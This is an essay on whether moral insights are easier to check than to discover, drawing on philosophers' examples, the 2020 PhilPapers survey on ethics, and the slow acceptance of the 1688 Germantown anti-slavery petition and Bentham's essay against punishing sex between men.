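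Peter can partly get around this problem. If the women warn him about an applicant who moves in anyway and then leaves all the cooking to them, Peter can see that they were right. An adviser can build up a record by making claims that people first doubt and later come to accept. But the record is only as good as those later judgments, and a manipulative adviser could build up an equally impressive one by changing people's minds for the worse. The record is most convincing when, as in Peter's case, much of what the adviser predicts can be observed.

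Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, defends learning from moral testimony. In her example, a teacher named Kevin is deciding whether to fail a student who has had trouble at home and has not completed the main paper. Kevin's more experienced colleague Lois tells him that failing the student would be wrong, and Harman thinks Kevin can come to know this because Lois says so. To address the possibility that Lois has only drawn Kevin's attention to reasons he can assess for himself, Harman imagines that Lois is in a hurry and emails him only the verdict. Harman thinks Kevin can still learn from it.

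An outsider can even be a better judge than the people involved. Mason describes a case from Paulina Sliwa in which an engaged couple, Tom and Sara, wonder whether it's fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents to pay more towards the wedding than Sara's. They ask a friend whose judgment they trust. The friend doesn't stand to gain from the answer, and M's sister has the same advantage over M, because she isn't jealous of D.

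Harman's more surprising proposal, which she calls speculative, is that true moral testimony can give people knowledge but false moral testimony can never justify a false belief. Her reason is that ordinary life contains a great deal of evidence for the moral truth. She imagines Carl, who works for a Mafia family and thinks that only loyalty matters morally. Carl's experience of his own pain is evidence that pain is bad, and so that other people's pain matters too. Someone who assured him that it didn't would be contradicting evidence he already had.

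This resembles the assumption Vlastos found in Socrates, with evidence in place of true beliefs. Harman adds that a person may only need to see a consideration in a new way to reach a moral truth, but that nothing they can deliberately do will ensure that they reach it. If so, some moral insights are hard to discover but quick to follow once someone else has found them. But Harman also says that people often think hard about morality, do their best and get it badly wrong. A person can have enough evidence to reject a false claim without being likely to reject it, and verification requires that they be likely to.

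Mason sees a different limit on testimony. Someone who doesn't know what a sycamore is learns almost nothing from hearing that a seed came from one, but she can easily ask what the word means. Murdoch, however, thought that people's understanding of moral words deepens with experience, so that our image of courage at forty differs from the one we had at twenty. Mason explains that a woman who has brought up a teenager may mean something different by "parental love" from a woman who has only looked after a baby. Mason concludes that people's concepts can become so different that one person cannot pass on what she knows to another.

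M could therefore tell her sister that D is spontaneous, and the sister might agree without grasping what M meant. It is hard to say how often this happens. M can also describe the occasions she has in mind, which is how a novelist gets readers to understand a character.

### How much of the discoverer's sensibility a checker needs

A moral sensibility is a trained capacity to notice what matters morally in a situation. McDowell, Dancy and Aristotle all give reasons to think that checking a moral insight depends on having one. But this could mean any of three things:

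- The checker needs the whole of the discoverer's sensibility.
- The checker needs some of it.
- The checker needs only to be able to see a feature of the situation once somebody points it out.

A checker does not seem to need the whole sensibility. An ordinary chess player can often see that a champion's move wins once the champion shows her the next few moves, even if she would never have found it herself. M is also a counterexample, because when she decided to look again, she could already recognise that snobbery and jealousy might be misleading her, though she did not yet see D as she later would. Aristotle could answer that people acquire good judgment through a good upbringing and only afterwards appreciate how good it is. This may be true of children, but M was an adult with settled opinions, and she improved on them by using the judgment she already had.

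Pointing something out often helps people see it. A well-known photograph looks like a random scatter of black blotches on a white background. Most people can't tell what it shows until someone says that it is a Dalmatian sniffing the ground and traces the outline of its head. Then they see the dog and find it hard to stop seeing it. McDowell described something similar in a 1978 article. If a man says that jazz sounds like a jumble of noise, a friend can't prove him wrong, but she can play him one piece next to another and choose her words carefully until he hears what she hears.

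M's sister could help her in the same way. Suppose M remembers D chattering all through a lunch and has always thought D was showing off. The sister reminds her that a shy guest sat next to D and was laughing by the end of the meal. M may see at once that D was putting the guest at ease. One of the women in Peter's house might point out that whenever she asked an applicant a question, he directed his answer to Peter. Peter lacks the alertness to have noticed this himself, but he only has to remember the interview to confirm it. In cases like these, moral insights are much easier to check than to discover.

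Pointing can also make people see something that isn't there. People see a face in a cloud after a friend describes it. The viewers of the photograph have better evidence for what they see, because separate blotches turn out to be the legs, ears and collar of one dog, and the photographer could confirm that a dog was there. The websites that changed Allen's mind about Martha probably pointed to real features of her behaviour. He may have been right that she interrupts him in meetings, but he was wrong about what the interruptions meant and how much they mattered.

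A person can therefore see a feature and still weigh it wrongly. Harman gives an example close to Kant's murderer at the door. Dawn believes she must never lie and must always answer direct questions honestly. Her friend Ethan runs into her house to hide from Fred, who wants to beat him up. Fred arrives and asks whether Ethan is there. Dawn knows Fred would believe a lie and soon calm down, but she tells him the truth, and Fred beats Ethan up.

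Dawn already knows that Ethan will be hurt, so telling her would achieve nothing. She is also right that honesty matters. If most readers are right, her mistake is giving it too much weight. Harman's other example is George, a father with a pack of Pokémon cards and a Lego set to give to his two children, Isaac and Harriet. Isaac badly wants the cards. Harriet prefers Lego, but she has quarrelled with Isaac and asks for the cards out of spite. George knows all this, tosses a coin to be fair, and gives Harriet the cards. Fairness matters too, and George can see every relevant feature of the situation as clearly as his critics can.

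A critic could offer Dawn or George a comparison with another case, but they would have to weigh the considerations in that case too. So the ability to see what someone points out is enough when the checker has overlooked something, but when the disagreement is about how much something matters, she also needs some moral sensibility of her own. How much she needs depends on the case. Nearly everyone has enough to see that George should have given Isaac the cards, but far fewer people may have enough to judge whether the kind friend should criticise the novel tonight. Those who don't have enough may be unable to tell that they don't.

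M's sister is somewhere in between. She can confirm that the shy guest was laughing, that D is casual with everyone and that M used to be jealous. She then has to decide how much good manners matter compared with warmth. If she and M were raised to care about manners in the same way, they may both still be too hard on D.

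## What professional philosophers agree and disagree on

Professional philosophers read arguments against their own views as part of their job. If practice makes anyone good at recognising sound moral arguments, it should do so for them, and we might then expect them to agree about much of ethics.

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports what professional philosophers believe. The survey ran in October and November 2020. In six English-speaking countries, it went to everyone with a regular post in a philosophy department that offers a bachelor's degree and has at least four members. In other countries, it went to philosophers in similar departments who publish in English. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that hosts the survey, lists it as the most recent one.

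Everyone answered 40 main questions and a random 10 of another 60, and could go on to answer the rest. For each question, they could accept a view, lean towards it, combine several views or reject them all. These are the results on ethics, counting people who accept a view together with those who lean towards it:

| Question | Most popular answer | Rival answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible in the first three months, in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% | 5% |
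| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% | 7% |
| Should one divert the trolley from five people towards one? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% | 23% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% | 12% |
| Should one push a man off the footbridge to save five? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% | 22% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both, 48% | Only the products, 26%; neither, 18% | 10% |
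| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% | 18% |

A clear majority of philosophers chose the same answer only on abortion and capital punishment. On the trolley case, the footbridge case and moral realism, more than half chose the same answer, but more than a third did not choose it. On eating animals and on the general moral theories, no answer reached half.

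Consequentialists, who include utilitarians, judge acts by their results. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a good person is like. The figures for the theories add up to more than 100% because about 15% of philosophers combined them.

Philosophers thus agree more about some particular practices than about any theory that would explain why those practices are right or wrong. This is what we would expect if people can see that killing one patient to save five is wrong without knowing which principle forbids it. But the agreement need not come from arguments. Philosophers who believe in God are much less likely to accept abortion (the correlation is −0.65, which is very strong for an opinion survey), and two-thirds of the philosophers surveyed are atheists. A profession with more religious members would probably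 be more divided about abortion, even if its members had all read the same articles.

### Changes since 2009, and what specialists think

The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, asked 30 questions, including ones on moral realism, general moral theories and the trolley problem. To measure change since then, Bourget and Chalmers compared similar groups of about 100 departments and counted only people who chose a single answer. Support for moral realism rose from 56% to 60%. Deontology fell from 25.9% to 22.5% and consequentialism from 23.6% to 21.3%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2%. The share who would not divert the trolley rose from 8% to 12%.

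Among people who answered both surveys, the share who would divert the trolley fell from 75% to 67%, one of the largest changes. Support for most views changed by less than two percentage points in this group, which Bourget and Chalmers take to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. Individuals may have changed their minds more often than this suggests, because one person giving up consequentialism cancels out another adopting it. Even so, opinion did not move towards any of the three theories over eleven years of new arguments.

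Specialists differ somewhat from other philosophers. Leaving out the "other" answers, 49% of specialists in normative ethics (the study of which acts are right and why) favour deontology, compared with 37% of other philosophers. They are also more likely to believe in general moral principles (76% against 59%) and slightly less likely to push the man off the footbridge (24% against 29%). Among specialists in applied ethics, 41% think eating meat is permissible, compared with 55% of other philosophers. The survey lists no significant difference between specialists and others on moral realism, abortion or capital punishment.

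If specialists are better judges, their opinions are some evidence about who is right. But a person's opinions can also affect what she chooses to study. Among philosophers of religion, 78% believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, most likely because believers are more interested in the subject. Vegetarians may be drawn to applied ethics in the same way.

### The argument from disagreement

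Many people take figures like these to show that philosophers cannot verify moral conclusions. Set out in full, the argument is:

(1) Professional philosophers have seen the best available arguments about the main questions of ethics.

(2) If some of those arguments were sound, and philosophers could tell which, most philosophers would come to accept the conclusions of the sound ones.

(3) On many of these questions, most philosophers have not come to accept any one answer.

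(4) So on those questions, either none of the arguments is sound or philosophers cannot reliably tell which ones are.

The conclusion leaves open the possibility that nobody has found a sound argument yet. Mathematicians disagreed for centuries about unsolved problems, and this did not show that they were bad at checking proofs. But they mostly withheld judgment until they had a proof, whereas philosophers who accept a theory of ethics have usually read an argument for it that they find convincing. Since these theories conflict, many of those philosophers must have accepted unsound arguments.

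The survey gives a minimum for how many are mistaken. If several answers exclude one another, at most one is true, so only the people who chose that one can be right. If the answers have shares s₁, s₂, ..., sₖ, then

share who are right ≤ max(s₁, s₂, ..., sₖ).

For example, at most 56% of the philosophers are right about the footbridge. At least 22% are wrong, because that is the share who would push, and more than that are wrong if pushing is right. On eating animals, at most 48% are right and at least 45% are wrong.

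Of the philosophers who chose exactly one of the three general theories, 38% chose virtue ethics, the most popular. So at most 38% of them chose the right theory, compared with the 33% we would expect if they had picked at random.

This calculation treats a slight leaning as a firm belief. It also assumes that the theories exclude one another, which some philosophers deny. Parfit argued late in his life that the best versions of Kant's ethics and of consequentialism agree about which acts are wrong. The questions about particular acts avoid this problem, since nobody can consistently hold both that one ought to push the man and that one ought not to. But the limit still assumes that each question has one right answer for everybody. If "wrong" just meant "wrong by my own standards", two philosophers could give opposite answers and both be right.

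The survey results can show that many philosophers have failed to find the truth, but they can't show that many have found it. If abortion is permissible, up to 82% of philosophers are right about it, but if it is impermissible, which the survey doesn't rule out, at most 13% are.

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion often agree completely about which arguments are valid. A utilitarian and her critic both accept that the principle of saving the most lives implies that the surgeon should kill her patient. Specialists in population ethics agree that certain beliefs conflict, but disagree about which to give up. Philosophers do disagree about logic itself, with 54% favouring classical logic and 26% some alternative. But they mostly dispute matters such as whether a sentence can be both true and false, which rarely affect a step in a moral argument.

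### Why opponents can deny a premise

David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who ran the survey, compares two lists of problems in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014): the 23 that the mathematician David Hilbert posed in 1900 and those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's, and they have come close on hardly any. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert chose problems for mathematicians to solve and Russell introduced beginners to ancient questions, but the difference is very large.

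Chalmers calls an argument decisive if it uses only premises and steps that the experts regard as undeniable or extremely hard to deny. Mathematicians and scientists can often get from such premises to surprising conclusions, but philosophers rarely can, because their arguments nearly always include a premise that an opponent can deny without much difficulty.

The transplant case shows how this works in ethics. A utilitarian who doesn't want to say that the surgeon should kill the patient can adopt a two-level theory. On this theory, people should follow firm rules in daily life, including a rule against killing patients, because following them does the most good in the long run. She then has to explain why the surgeon should follow the rule on the one occasion when breaking it would do more good, but she can accept that difficulty. Her critic has refuted a simple version of utilitarianism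 and now faces a more complicated one. Chalmers thinks philosophical arguments typically lead to this kind of "sophisticated disagreement".

He admits that this does not explain why premises are so much easier to deny in philosophy. One possible answer is that some areas have no objective truth for philosophers to converge on, and he has some sympathy with this view about ethics. But it would not explain why philosophers also disagree about whether moral realism is true.

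Chalmers leaves open that philosophical arguments sometimes give people knowledge. He says he would still know he was conscious however many of his colleagues denied it. Similarly, a philosopher might have a sound argument that eating meat is wrong, judge its premises correctly and know its conclusion, even if half of her profession disagrees. Disagreement among experts is a bigger problem for an outsider who wants to learn from them, because she has to work out which of them judged correctly.

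### Van Inwagen's ideal audience

Requiring an argument to convince actual opponents may be asking too much. Callicles had good reasons to resist Socrates, and a philosopher who has defended a theory for thirty years has similar ones. In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), Peter van Inwagen proposed a standard that doesn't require convincing such people. According to *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, he counts an argument for a claim as successful if it would convince ideal reasoners who began with no opinion about the claim, even with an ideal opponent there to answer it.

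Van Inwagen thinks no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion meets this standard. Chalmers replies that disagreement among real philosophers falls far short of showing this, because human beings are far from ideal. He suggests a less demanding test: whether an argument would persuade every competent person who had no prior opinion. He thinks few arguments for positive conclusions would pass even this test, since the ablest philosophers seem to disagree about as much as other philosophers do.

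Most of the philosophers in the survey already had opinions when they encountered the arguments, which is one weakness of the argument from disagreement. Both standards correct for this. But nobody can assemble van Inwagen's audience of ideal reasoners, so a person who wants to know whether an argument would convince them has to imagine their response, and she will probably imagine them agreeing with her.

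### The order of the cases

Several experiments suggest that philosophers' moral intuitions are not entirely stable, which gives more reason to doubt their judgment than if they only started from different but stable intuitions. Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published two of these experiments, in 2012 and 2015, on whether the order in which philosophers read moral cases affects their verdicts.

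In the first experiment, the order of the cases swayed philosophers about as much as it swayed other academics and people outside universities. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

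Bourget and Chalmers found the same thing in their survey, which varied the order of the questions. Among philosophers who would not push the man off the footbridge, 84% of those who saw the trolley question first said they would divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge question first. The order therefore changed the trolley answer for roughly one in six of these philosophers.

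Some of the philosophers who saw the footbridge case first had just refused to kill one person to save five, and they probably wanted their trolley answer to be consistent with that. Those who answered the trolley question first had not yet made that refusal. It is less likely that the footbridge case taught philosophers something relevant to the trolley. That could be true of a student hearing both cases for the first time, but most professional philosophers have known them for years.

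Most moral judgments may be steadier than this. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant order effect in any of them. One pair was the footbridge case and the general ethical theories, and there was no sign that reading about the footbridge first changed which theory philosophers chose. This does not contradict Schwitzgebel and Cushman, because a principle about using people as means is much closer to the cases than a whole ethical theory is.

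### Whether the survey exaggerates the disagreement

Surveys of philosophers mostly ask about questions that philosophers still dispute. Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* gives the example of whether all people are equal, which philosophers once argued about but no longer treat as a big question. Leaving out such questions makes philosophers look more divided than they are. Chalmers says that to correct for this, we would need surveys from 1809 and 1909, so that we could see how far later philosophers came to agree on the questions those generations thought important. He expects that the sciences would still show much more agreement. He also notes that society in general came to agree about equality when philosophers did, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from checking arguments.

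Philosophers also agree more about which views have failed than about which are true. Chalmers informally asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone in the profession regards as establishing their conclusions. Most suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views, such as the transplant case against simple versions of utilitarianism.

This fits the idea that counterexamples are easier to check than principles, and is probably the best evidence in the profession that people can verify some moral insights they did not discover. Ruling out false views would eventually leave the true one if there were only a few candidates. But the utilitarian's two-level theory shows how easily a refuted view can return in a new form, so the list of candidates may not get shorter.

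Another reply is that philosophers have a professional reason to disagree. A journal is much more likely to publish an objection to a famous argument than an article reporting that the argument is correct. The survey was anonymous by default, so nobody needed to disagree in it to help their career, but someone who has spent years defending a view in print may well have come to believe it. Chalmers accepts that such incentives matter, but he points out that scientists have careers and loyalties too. He doubts that incentives alone explain why scientists have agreed on so much more.

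The first premise of the argument from disagreement is also questionable, because few philosophers have read the best arguments on every topic. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), Lewis Ross writes that philosophers have divided their work among specialists, as scientists do, but have not come to agree on the big questions. He adds that they are notoriously reluctant to defer to one another. Most mathematicians accept a theorem outside their own field because specialists have checked it, so more of them agree on the theorem than have read its proof. By contrast, a logician who answers a question about eating animals may be relying on her own intuition and an article she read as a student.

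If that were the main cause of disagreement, specialists should mostly agree with one another. On some questions they come closer to agreement. For example, 88% of the specialists in normative ethics who gave a definite answer would divert the trolley. But specialists have also read the most arguments about the general theories, and of those who chose among these theories, only about half favour deontology.

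## How long two moral arguments waited for acceptance

Eleven years of new arguments barely changed what philosophers think about ethics, but eleven years may be too short to tell. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, yet for centuries the people who argued against it persuaded almost nobody. In 1688 four settlers near Philadelphia gave their fellow Quakers a short argument against keeping slaves. The Quakers of Philadelphia banned slaveholding among their members 88 years later, and slavery in the United States lasted another 89 years after that. If good moral arguments are easy to check, it is puzzling that this one took so long to be accepted.

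### The Germantown petition

Gerret Hendricks, Francis Daniel Pastorius and the brothers Derick and Abraham op de Graeff lived in Germantown, among Dutch and German Quakers who had come to Pennsylvania for religious freedom. They found that English Quakers there held Africans as slaves. Their petition, which the National Park Service dates to 18 April 1688, takes only a few minutes to read in the modernised text of Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest* (2026). Its main argument is:

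(1) We should treat other people as we would want them to treat us, whatever their descent or colour.

(2) None of us would want anyone to sell us into slavery for life.

(3) So we should not buy, sell or keep slaves.

A Quaker in 1688 could check this argument quickly. He already accepted the first premise, the golden rule, from the Gospels. To check the second, he only had to ask himself whether he would want to be a slave. The signers reminded him how frightened people at sea were when they saw a strange ship, because it might be Turkish and its crew might sell them as slaves. Like Socrates, the signers argued from what their readers already believed.

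The golden rule needs exceptions. Kant later objected that a criminal could use it to tell a judge not to sentence him. The signers had allowed for this by excluding "evildoers", but a slaveholder might have proposed another exception, perhaps for captives taken in war. The signers also had an argument that did not depend on the golden rule. Quakers agreed that stealing was wrong and that an honest person does not buy stolen goods. The signers had heard that most of the Africans came to Pennsylvania against their will and that kidnappers had taken many of them, so anyone who bought them was helping the thieves.

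The signers took the petition to their monthly meeting, which, according to BlackPast's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery (1688)*, thought the matter just but too consequential for such a small body to judge. In June the quarterly meeting in Philadelphia called it "a thing of too great a weight for this meeting to determine", in notes that ExplorePAHistory transcribes. The yearly meeting also declined to judge, because the question had "so general a relation to many other parts", as Mueller quotes in *Protest, 1688*. The petition then went to London, but there is no evidence that anyone discussed it there.

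None of the Pennsylvania meetings named a fault in the argument. The signers had asked anyone who thought Christians were free to keep slaves to explain why, and the minutes contain no explanation. The members may have seen no answer but not wanted to quarrel with slave owners, who included William Penn, the colony's founder. So their silence is weak evidence that they could not recognize a good argument.

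The yearly meeting took its first small step against slavery in 1696, when it advised Quakers not to encourage the import of more Africans. It was responding to a paper from a Welsh Quaker named Cadwalader Morgan. Morgan had thought of buying a slave to have more time for things like going to meetings, but he worried that the slave might run away or cause more trouble than he was worth. He waited for God to guide him and concluded that he was not free to buy one. Morgan's paper contains much less argument than the Germantown petition, but it got a better answer, possibly because the meeting could respond to it without telling anyone to free a slave.

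| Year | Event | Years after the petition |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 | Philadelphia Quakers discourage the import of slaves | 8 |
| 1776 | Philadelphia Quakers ban slaveholding among members | 88 |
| 1807 | Britain abolishes its slave trade | 119 |
| 1833 | Britain passes a law to abolish slavery in most of its empire | 145 |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery | 177 |

### Four delays

These figures combine four delays: the time until somebody states an argument, until many people read it, until readers with nothing at stake accept it, and until the law changes. Only the third delay gives us much evidence of how hard the argument is to check.

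The petition was far from the first statement of the case against slavery. In about 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, attacked slave owning in a sermon on Ecclesiastes. He said that nobody could name a price for human beings because God had made them in his own image. Some seven centuries earlier, Aristotle reported that some people thought slavery contrary to nature, though he disagreed with them. Enslaved people must have had their own objections, but few could record them. Finding an argument against slavery was therefore not very hard. The slow part was getting it accepted, whereas the factors of a large number are slow to find and quick to check.

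Hardly anyone read the Germantown petition, however. The two-page manuscript disappeared after 1688 until Nathan Kite published it in 1844, after the British had abolished slavery in most of their empire. The Philadelphia Quakers who banned slaveholding in 1776 had learned similar arguments from others, such as the Quaker writers John Woolman and Anthony Benezet, and had not spent the previous 88 years considering the petition.

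Thomas Clarkson, who came close to being a disinterested reader, went from ignorance to conviction about slavery within months. In 1785 Cambridge held a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Clarkson, a student who knew almost nothing about the subject, entered because he wanted the prize. He read what he could find, including a book by Benezet, and won. He later recalled that he was riding to London afterwards when he got off his horse, sat down by the road and thought that if his essay was true, somebody should end the slave trade.

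In 1787 Clarkson helped found a committee to abolish the British slave trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems, sermons and petitions spread across Britain within a few years, and how people of different classes and churches stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. Many petitioners had probably never studied an argument about slavery, so they may have accepted the conclusion without verifying it. But opinion changed very fast compared with the 1,400 years since Gregory's sermon.

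The trade continued for 15 years after the vote. The House of Lords delayed the measure, and a conservative reaction against the French Revolution weakened the campaign. The delay came from the difficulty of passing a law, so it is almost no evidence about how hard the argument was to check.

### Bentham's unpublished essay

Around 1785, when Clarkson was writing his prize essay, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) wrote more than 60 pages against punishing sex between men, for which the penalty in England was hanging. He called the offence "paederasty", his term for sex between males in general. Many of his examples from ancient Greece and Rome involve boys, and readers today would not accept that boys could consent.

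Bentham believed that the law should punish an act only to prevent some greater harm, so in *Offences Against One's Self* (1978) he asks whom this act hurts. He answers that it doesn't hurt the two participants, since both are willing. (If one is unwilling, Bentham says, the act is a different offence, a kind of rape.) Other people have nothing to fear, because it happens only to those who choose it. If their example leads others to do the same, no harm follows from that either.

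He then answers the usual reasons for punishment. Montesquieu had suggested that the practice weakened men, but Bentham replies that it was common among the Greeks and Romans, who were reputed to be braver than any modern nation. Voltaire had said that it would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham calculates that less than a hundredth of men's sexual capacity is enough to keep up the population. He adds that if failing to have children deserved burning, monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire. He answers the worry that women would lose husbands by saying that men would still want children, family alliances and a companion for life.

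That leaves the disgust other people feel. Bentham admits that it is painful and that a legislator should count the pain as a harm, but he thinks the disgust rests on prejudice, which argument can reduce. He adds that if disgust were a good enough reason to burn someone, a Protestant could not consistently condemn the Spanish for burning Moors.

A reader could check much of this against history or ordinary experience. The moral premise, that the law should punish only what is harmful, is harder to check. Someone who thinks the law should also forbid harmless immorality could accept all of Bentham's replies to Montesquieu and Voltaire without changing her mind. Bentham calls the practice an abomination and says he had tormented himself for years looking for a good reason to punish it so severely. If he was sincere, he followed the argument against his own feelings, but he may have written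 this to reassure hostile readers. He suspected that most people would not listen, since "few persons have calmness to attend to" such reasoning.

Bentham did not publish the essay. The historian Philip Schofield, who directs the project that edits Bentham's papers, says Bentham believed that publishing his writings on sex would ruin his reputation. His fear was reasonable, since the authorities had suppressed and prosecuted a defence of love between males that Thomas Cannon printed in 1749. Cannon's text survives only in the passages that the indictment quoted, according to *Translation and the homosexual canon*. In 1779 Bentham wrote to a Swiss society that was offering a prize for a penal code to ask whether it wanted competitors' frank opinions about "crimes of impurity".

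The New Republic's *The Improlific Appetite* describes how Bentham kept returning to the subject until 1824, filling hundreds more pages. After his death, his editor, John Bowring, left out whatever he thought would offend Victorian readers, according to Horváth's *Az ismeretlen Jeremy Bentham* (2008). The 1785 essay was not published until 1978.

By then Parliament had already changed the law. The Sexual Offences Act of 1967 made private sex between men over 21 legal in England and Wales, 182 years after Bentham wrote his essay. The public could not have read the essay at any time during those years, so we cannot infer from the delay whether readers could have recognised that he was right.

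The English public eventually got to judge an argument similar to Bentham's. In 1954 the government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden, and in 1957 all but one of its members recommended that private sex between consenting men over 21 should no longer be a crime. They said that some private immorality was not the law's business, which is close to Bentham's conclusion, but they did not say that sex between men was morally acceptable. The judge Patrick Devlin objected in 1959 that a society may use the criminal law to protect its shared morality. A reader of Bentham could have disputed the same premise in 1785.

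Parliament discussed reform in 1960, 1962 and 1966 before it passed the Act, according to UK Parliament. Reform did not reach Scotland until 1980 and Northern Ireland until 1982. The National Archives notes that the Act excluded the armed forces and merchant navy and set a higher age of consent than for sex between men and women. The length of the delay therefore depends on which of these dates counts as acceptance.

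France repealed its sodomy laws in 1791, six years after Bentham wrote. Yet Doing History in Public's *Homosexuality in the 'Enlightenment'?* (2025) says that published defences of sodomy were rare there and elsewhere. A law can change before most people have read a good argument for changing it, or long after.

### Why people did not accept the arguments sooner

People who did hear the argument against slavery may have been unable to recognise that it was right. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships until 1754. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade, and looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He knew the golden rule, and knew far better than the Germantown petitioners what happened on the ships.

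An 80,000 Hours interview with the historian Christopher Brown gives a broader reason to doubt that people easily recognised the truth. Critics in many societies questioned slavery, but a lasting and successful campaign against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If the argument were easy to recognise as sound, we might expect several such campaigns to have started independently. However, Brown thinks these campaigns were rare mainly because slavery was so important economically, which suggests that people had reasons not to want to accept the argument.

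The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams puts more weight on such reasons. In "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance" (1994), she argues that people who take part in a cruel practice usually could have known it was wrong and chose not to find out. She calls this refusal to know what one can and should know "affected ignorance". An example is a man who invests in a slave ship and takes care never to ask what happens on board. The petition supports her view a little, since the Quakers' fear of Turkish ships shows they knew what slavery would be like for them.

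If Moody-Adams is right, people with little to lose should usually accept the argument sooner. The signers in Germantown and the British public fit this, since both turned against slavery before most Caribbean planters did. But for generations, most people in Britain had owned no slaves and still done nothing to oppose slavery. Cheap sugar gave them some reason not to ask questions, but a much weaker one than planters had. Money explains even less about the laws against sex between men, because hardly anyone profited from the executions. Fear may explain more, because anyone who defended such men could be suspected himself.

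Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, doubts that argument alone could have won acceptance. In a lecture on British abolition, she argues that power biases the moral beliefs of people who have it, and that they easily find reasons for what benefits them. Petitions, boycotts and slave revolts forced them to notice people they had ignored. Abolition then let everyone see what happened when former slaves worked for wages. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson calls such attempts "experiments in living", and argues that they are more likely to correct biases when everyone they affect can help design and interpret them.

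Defenders of slavery had said that freed people would not work without force. After full emancipation in 1838, many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm their own land, and sugar production fell. A planter could say that this proved him right, but the freed people could answer that they were working hard for themselves. Sugar exports alone would not have shown this, so Anderson seems right that the freed people had to help decide what the experiment showed.

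Experience of this kind mostly tests factual claims. It can show that free people will work, but it cannot by itself show that they have a right to be free even if they won't. Still, defenders of slavery relied heavily on factual claims, and their case was weaker without them. France tested Voltaire's prediction in the same way after 1791, and its population did not die out. It grew unusually slowly in the nineteenth century, but couples' decisions to have fewer children are enough to explain that. Anderson's lecture on abolition draws on only one country's history, however, and people elsewhere may have changed their minds for other reasons.

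Kwame Anthony Appiah proposes a different cause in *The Honor Code* (2010). He studied the end of duelling in Britain, foot-binding in China and the Atlantic slave trade, and found that the moral arguments against each practice had been familiar long before it ended. People gave up the practice when it began to seem dishonourable. British workers, for example, came to resent slavery as an insult to everyone who worked with their hands. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown likewise traces the British campaign to the new political and moral climate after the American Revolution rather than to a new argument.

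The Germantown signers also appealed to honour, warning that Pennsylvania had a bad name in Europe because its Quakers treated people like cattle. This didn't persuade the yearly meeting in 1688, so an appeal to honour needs the right audience too. But if Appiah is right, some people had accepted the argument long before they acted on it, just as philosophy professors can condemn eating meat and still eat it. Laws and behaviour would then be poor evidence of when people first recognised a sound argument.

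These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for verification. Newton's case suggests that a sincere person can miss a sound argument for decades. Moody-Adams's view implies that he could have checked the argument but avoided doing so. Anderson's view implies that he was probably a poor judge as long as he considered the question alone or with other slave traders, however honestly he tried.

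### What we can infer from a long delay

The arguments against slavery and against punishing sex between men are also unusual examples, because people chose them knowing that they were later accepted. Suppose that readers in 1700 came across 100 arguments against the customs of their time, 10 of them sound, and rejected them all. A historian who studied only the 10 sound arguments would conclude that the readers were always wrong. If she studied all 100, she would find that they were right 90 times. But they would also have been right 90 times if they had rejected every argument unread, so this record wouldn't show that they could verify arguments either. To find out, she would need to know whether they accepted sound arguments more often than unsound ones.

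The historical record makes it hard to tell how readily people recognise sound moral arguments. People remember the rejected arguments that later won, because these make good stories. They mostly forget the ones that were rightly rejected, and they may hardly notice a sound argument that everyone accepted at once. People also accept bad arguments. In the early twentieth century, many educated people accepted the case for eugenics, and more than thirty American states passed laws allowing doctors to sterilise people without their consent. Someone in 1925 who judged moral arguments by whether they had recently won acceptance might have counted eugenics as a moral insight.

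We have the same problem, because we use our own moral beliefs to judge which arguments were sound. Schofield reports that Bentham defended infanticide in later manuscripts. He thought killing a newborn was better than letting its unmarried mother fall into prostitution, and kinder than letting the child live a life of suffering. Most people today think he was ahead of his time about sex between men and badly wrong about infanticide. They may well be right, but he drew both conclusions from the same principle, and a reader in 1820 who rejected both could not have used today's opinions to decide which one to reconsider.

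This is no reason to doubt that slavery was wrong, but we can't infer from two successful arguments how often people recognise sound ones. We can't infer it from arguments that people still reject either, because if some of them are sound, we have failed to notice too.

Better evidence would come from people who read an argument when it was new and had nothing to gain or lose from it. Letters and diaries might show how soon such readers of Benezet's book were convinced, or which premise they denied if they weren't. The other students who entered the Cambridge competition in 1785 would be especially useful, because they answered the same question as Clarkson and had little stake in it beyond the prize. Clarkson is famous because the evidence convinced him so completely, and we would learn more about verification from knowing how many of his rivals argued that slavery was lawful.

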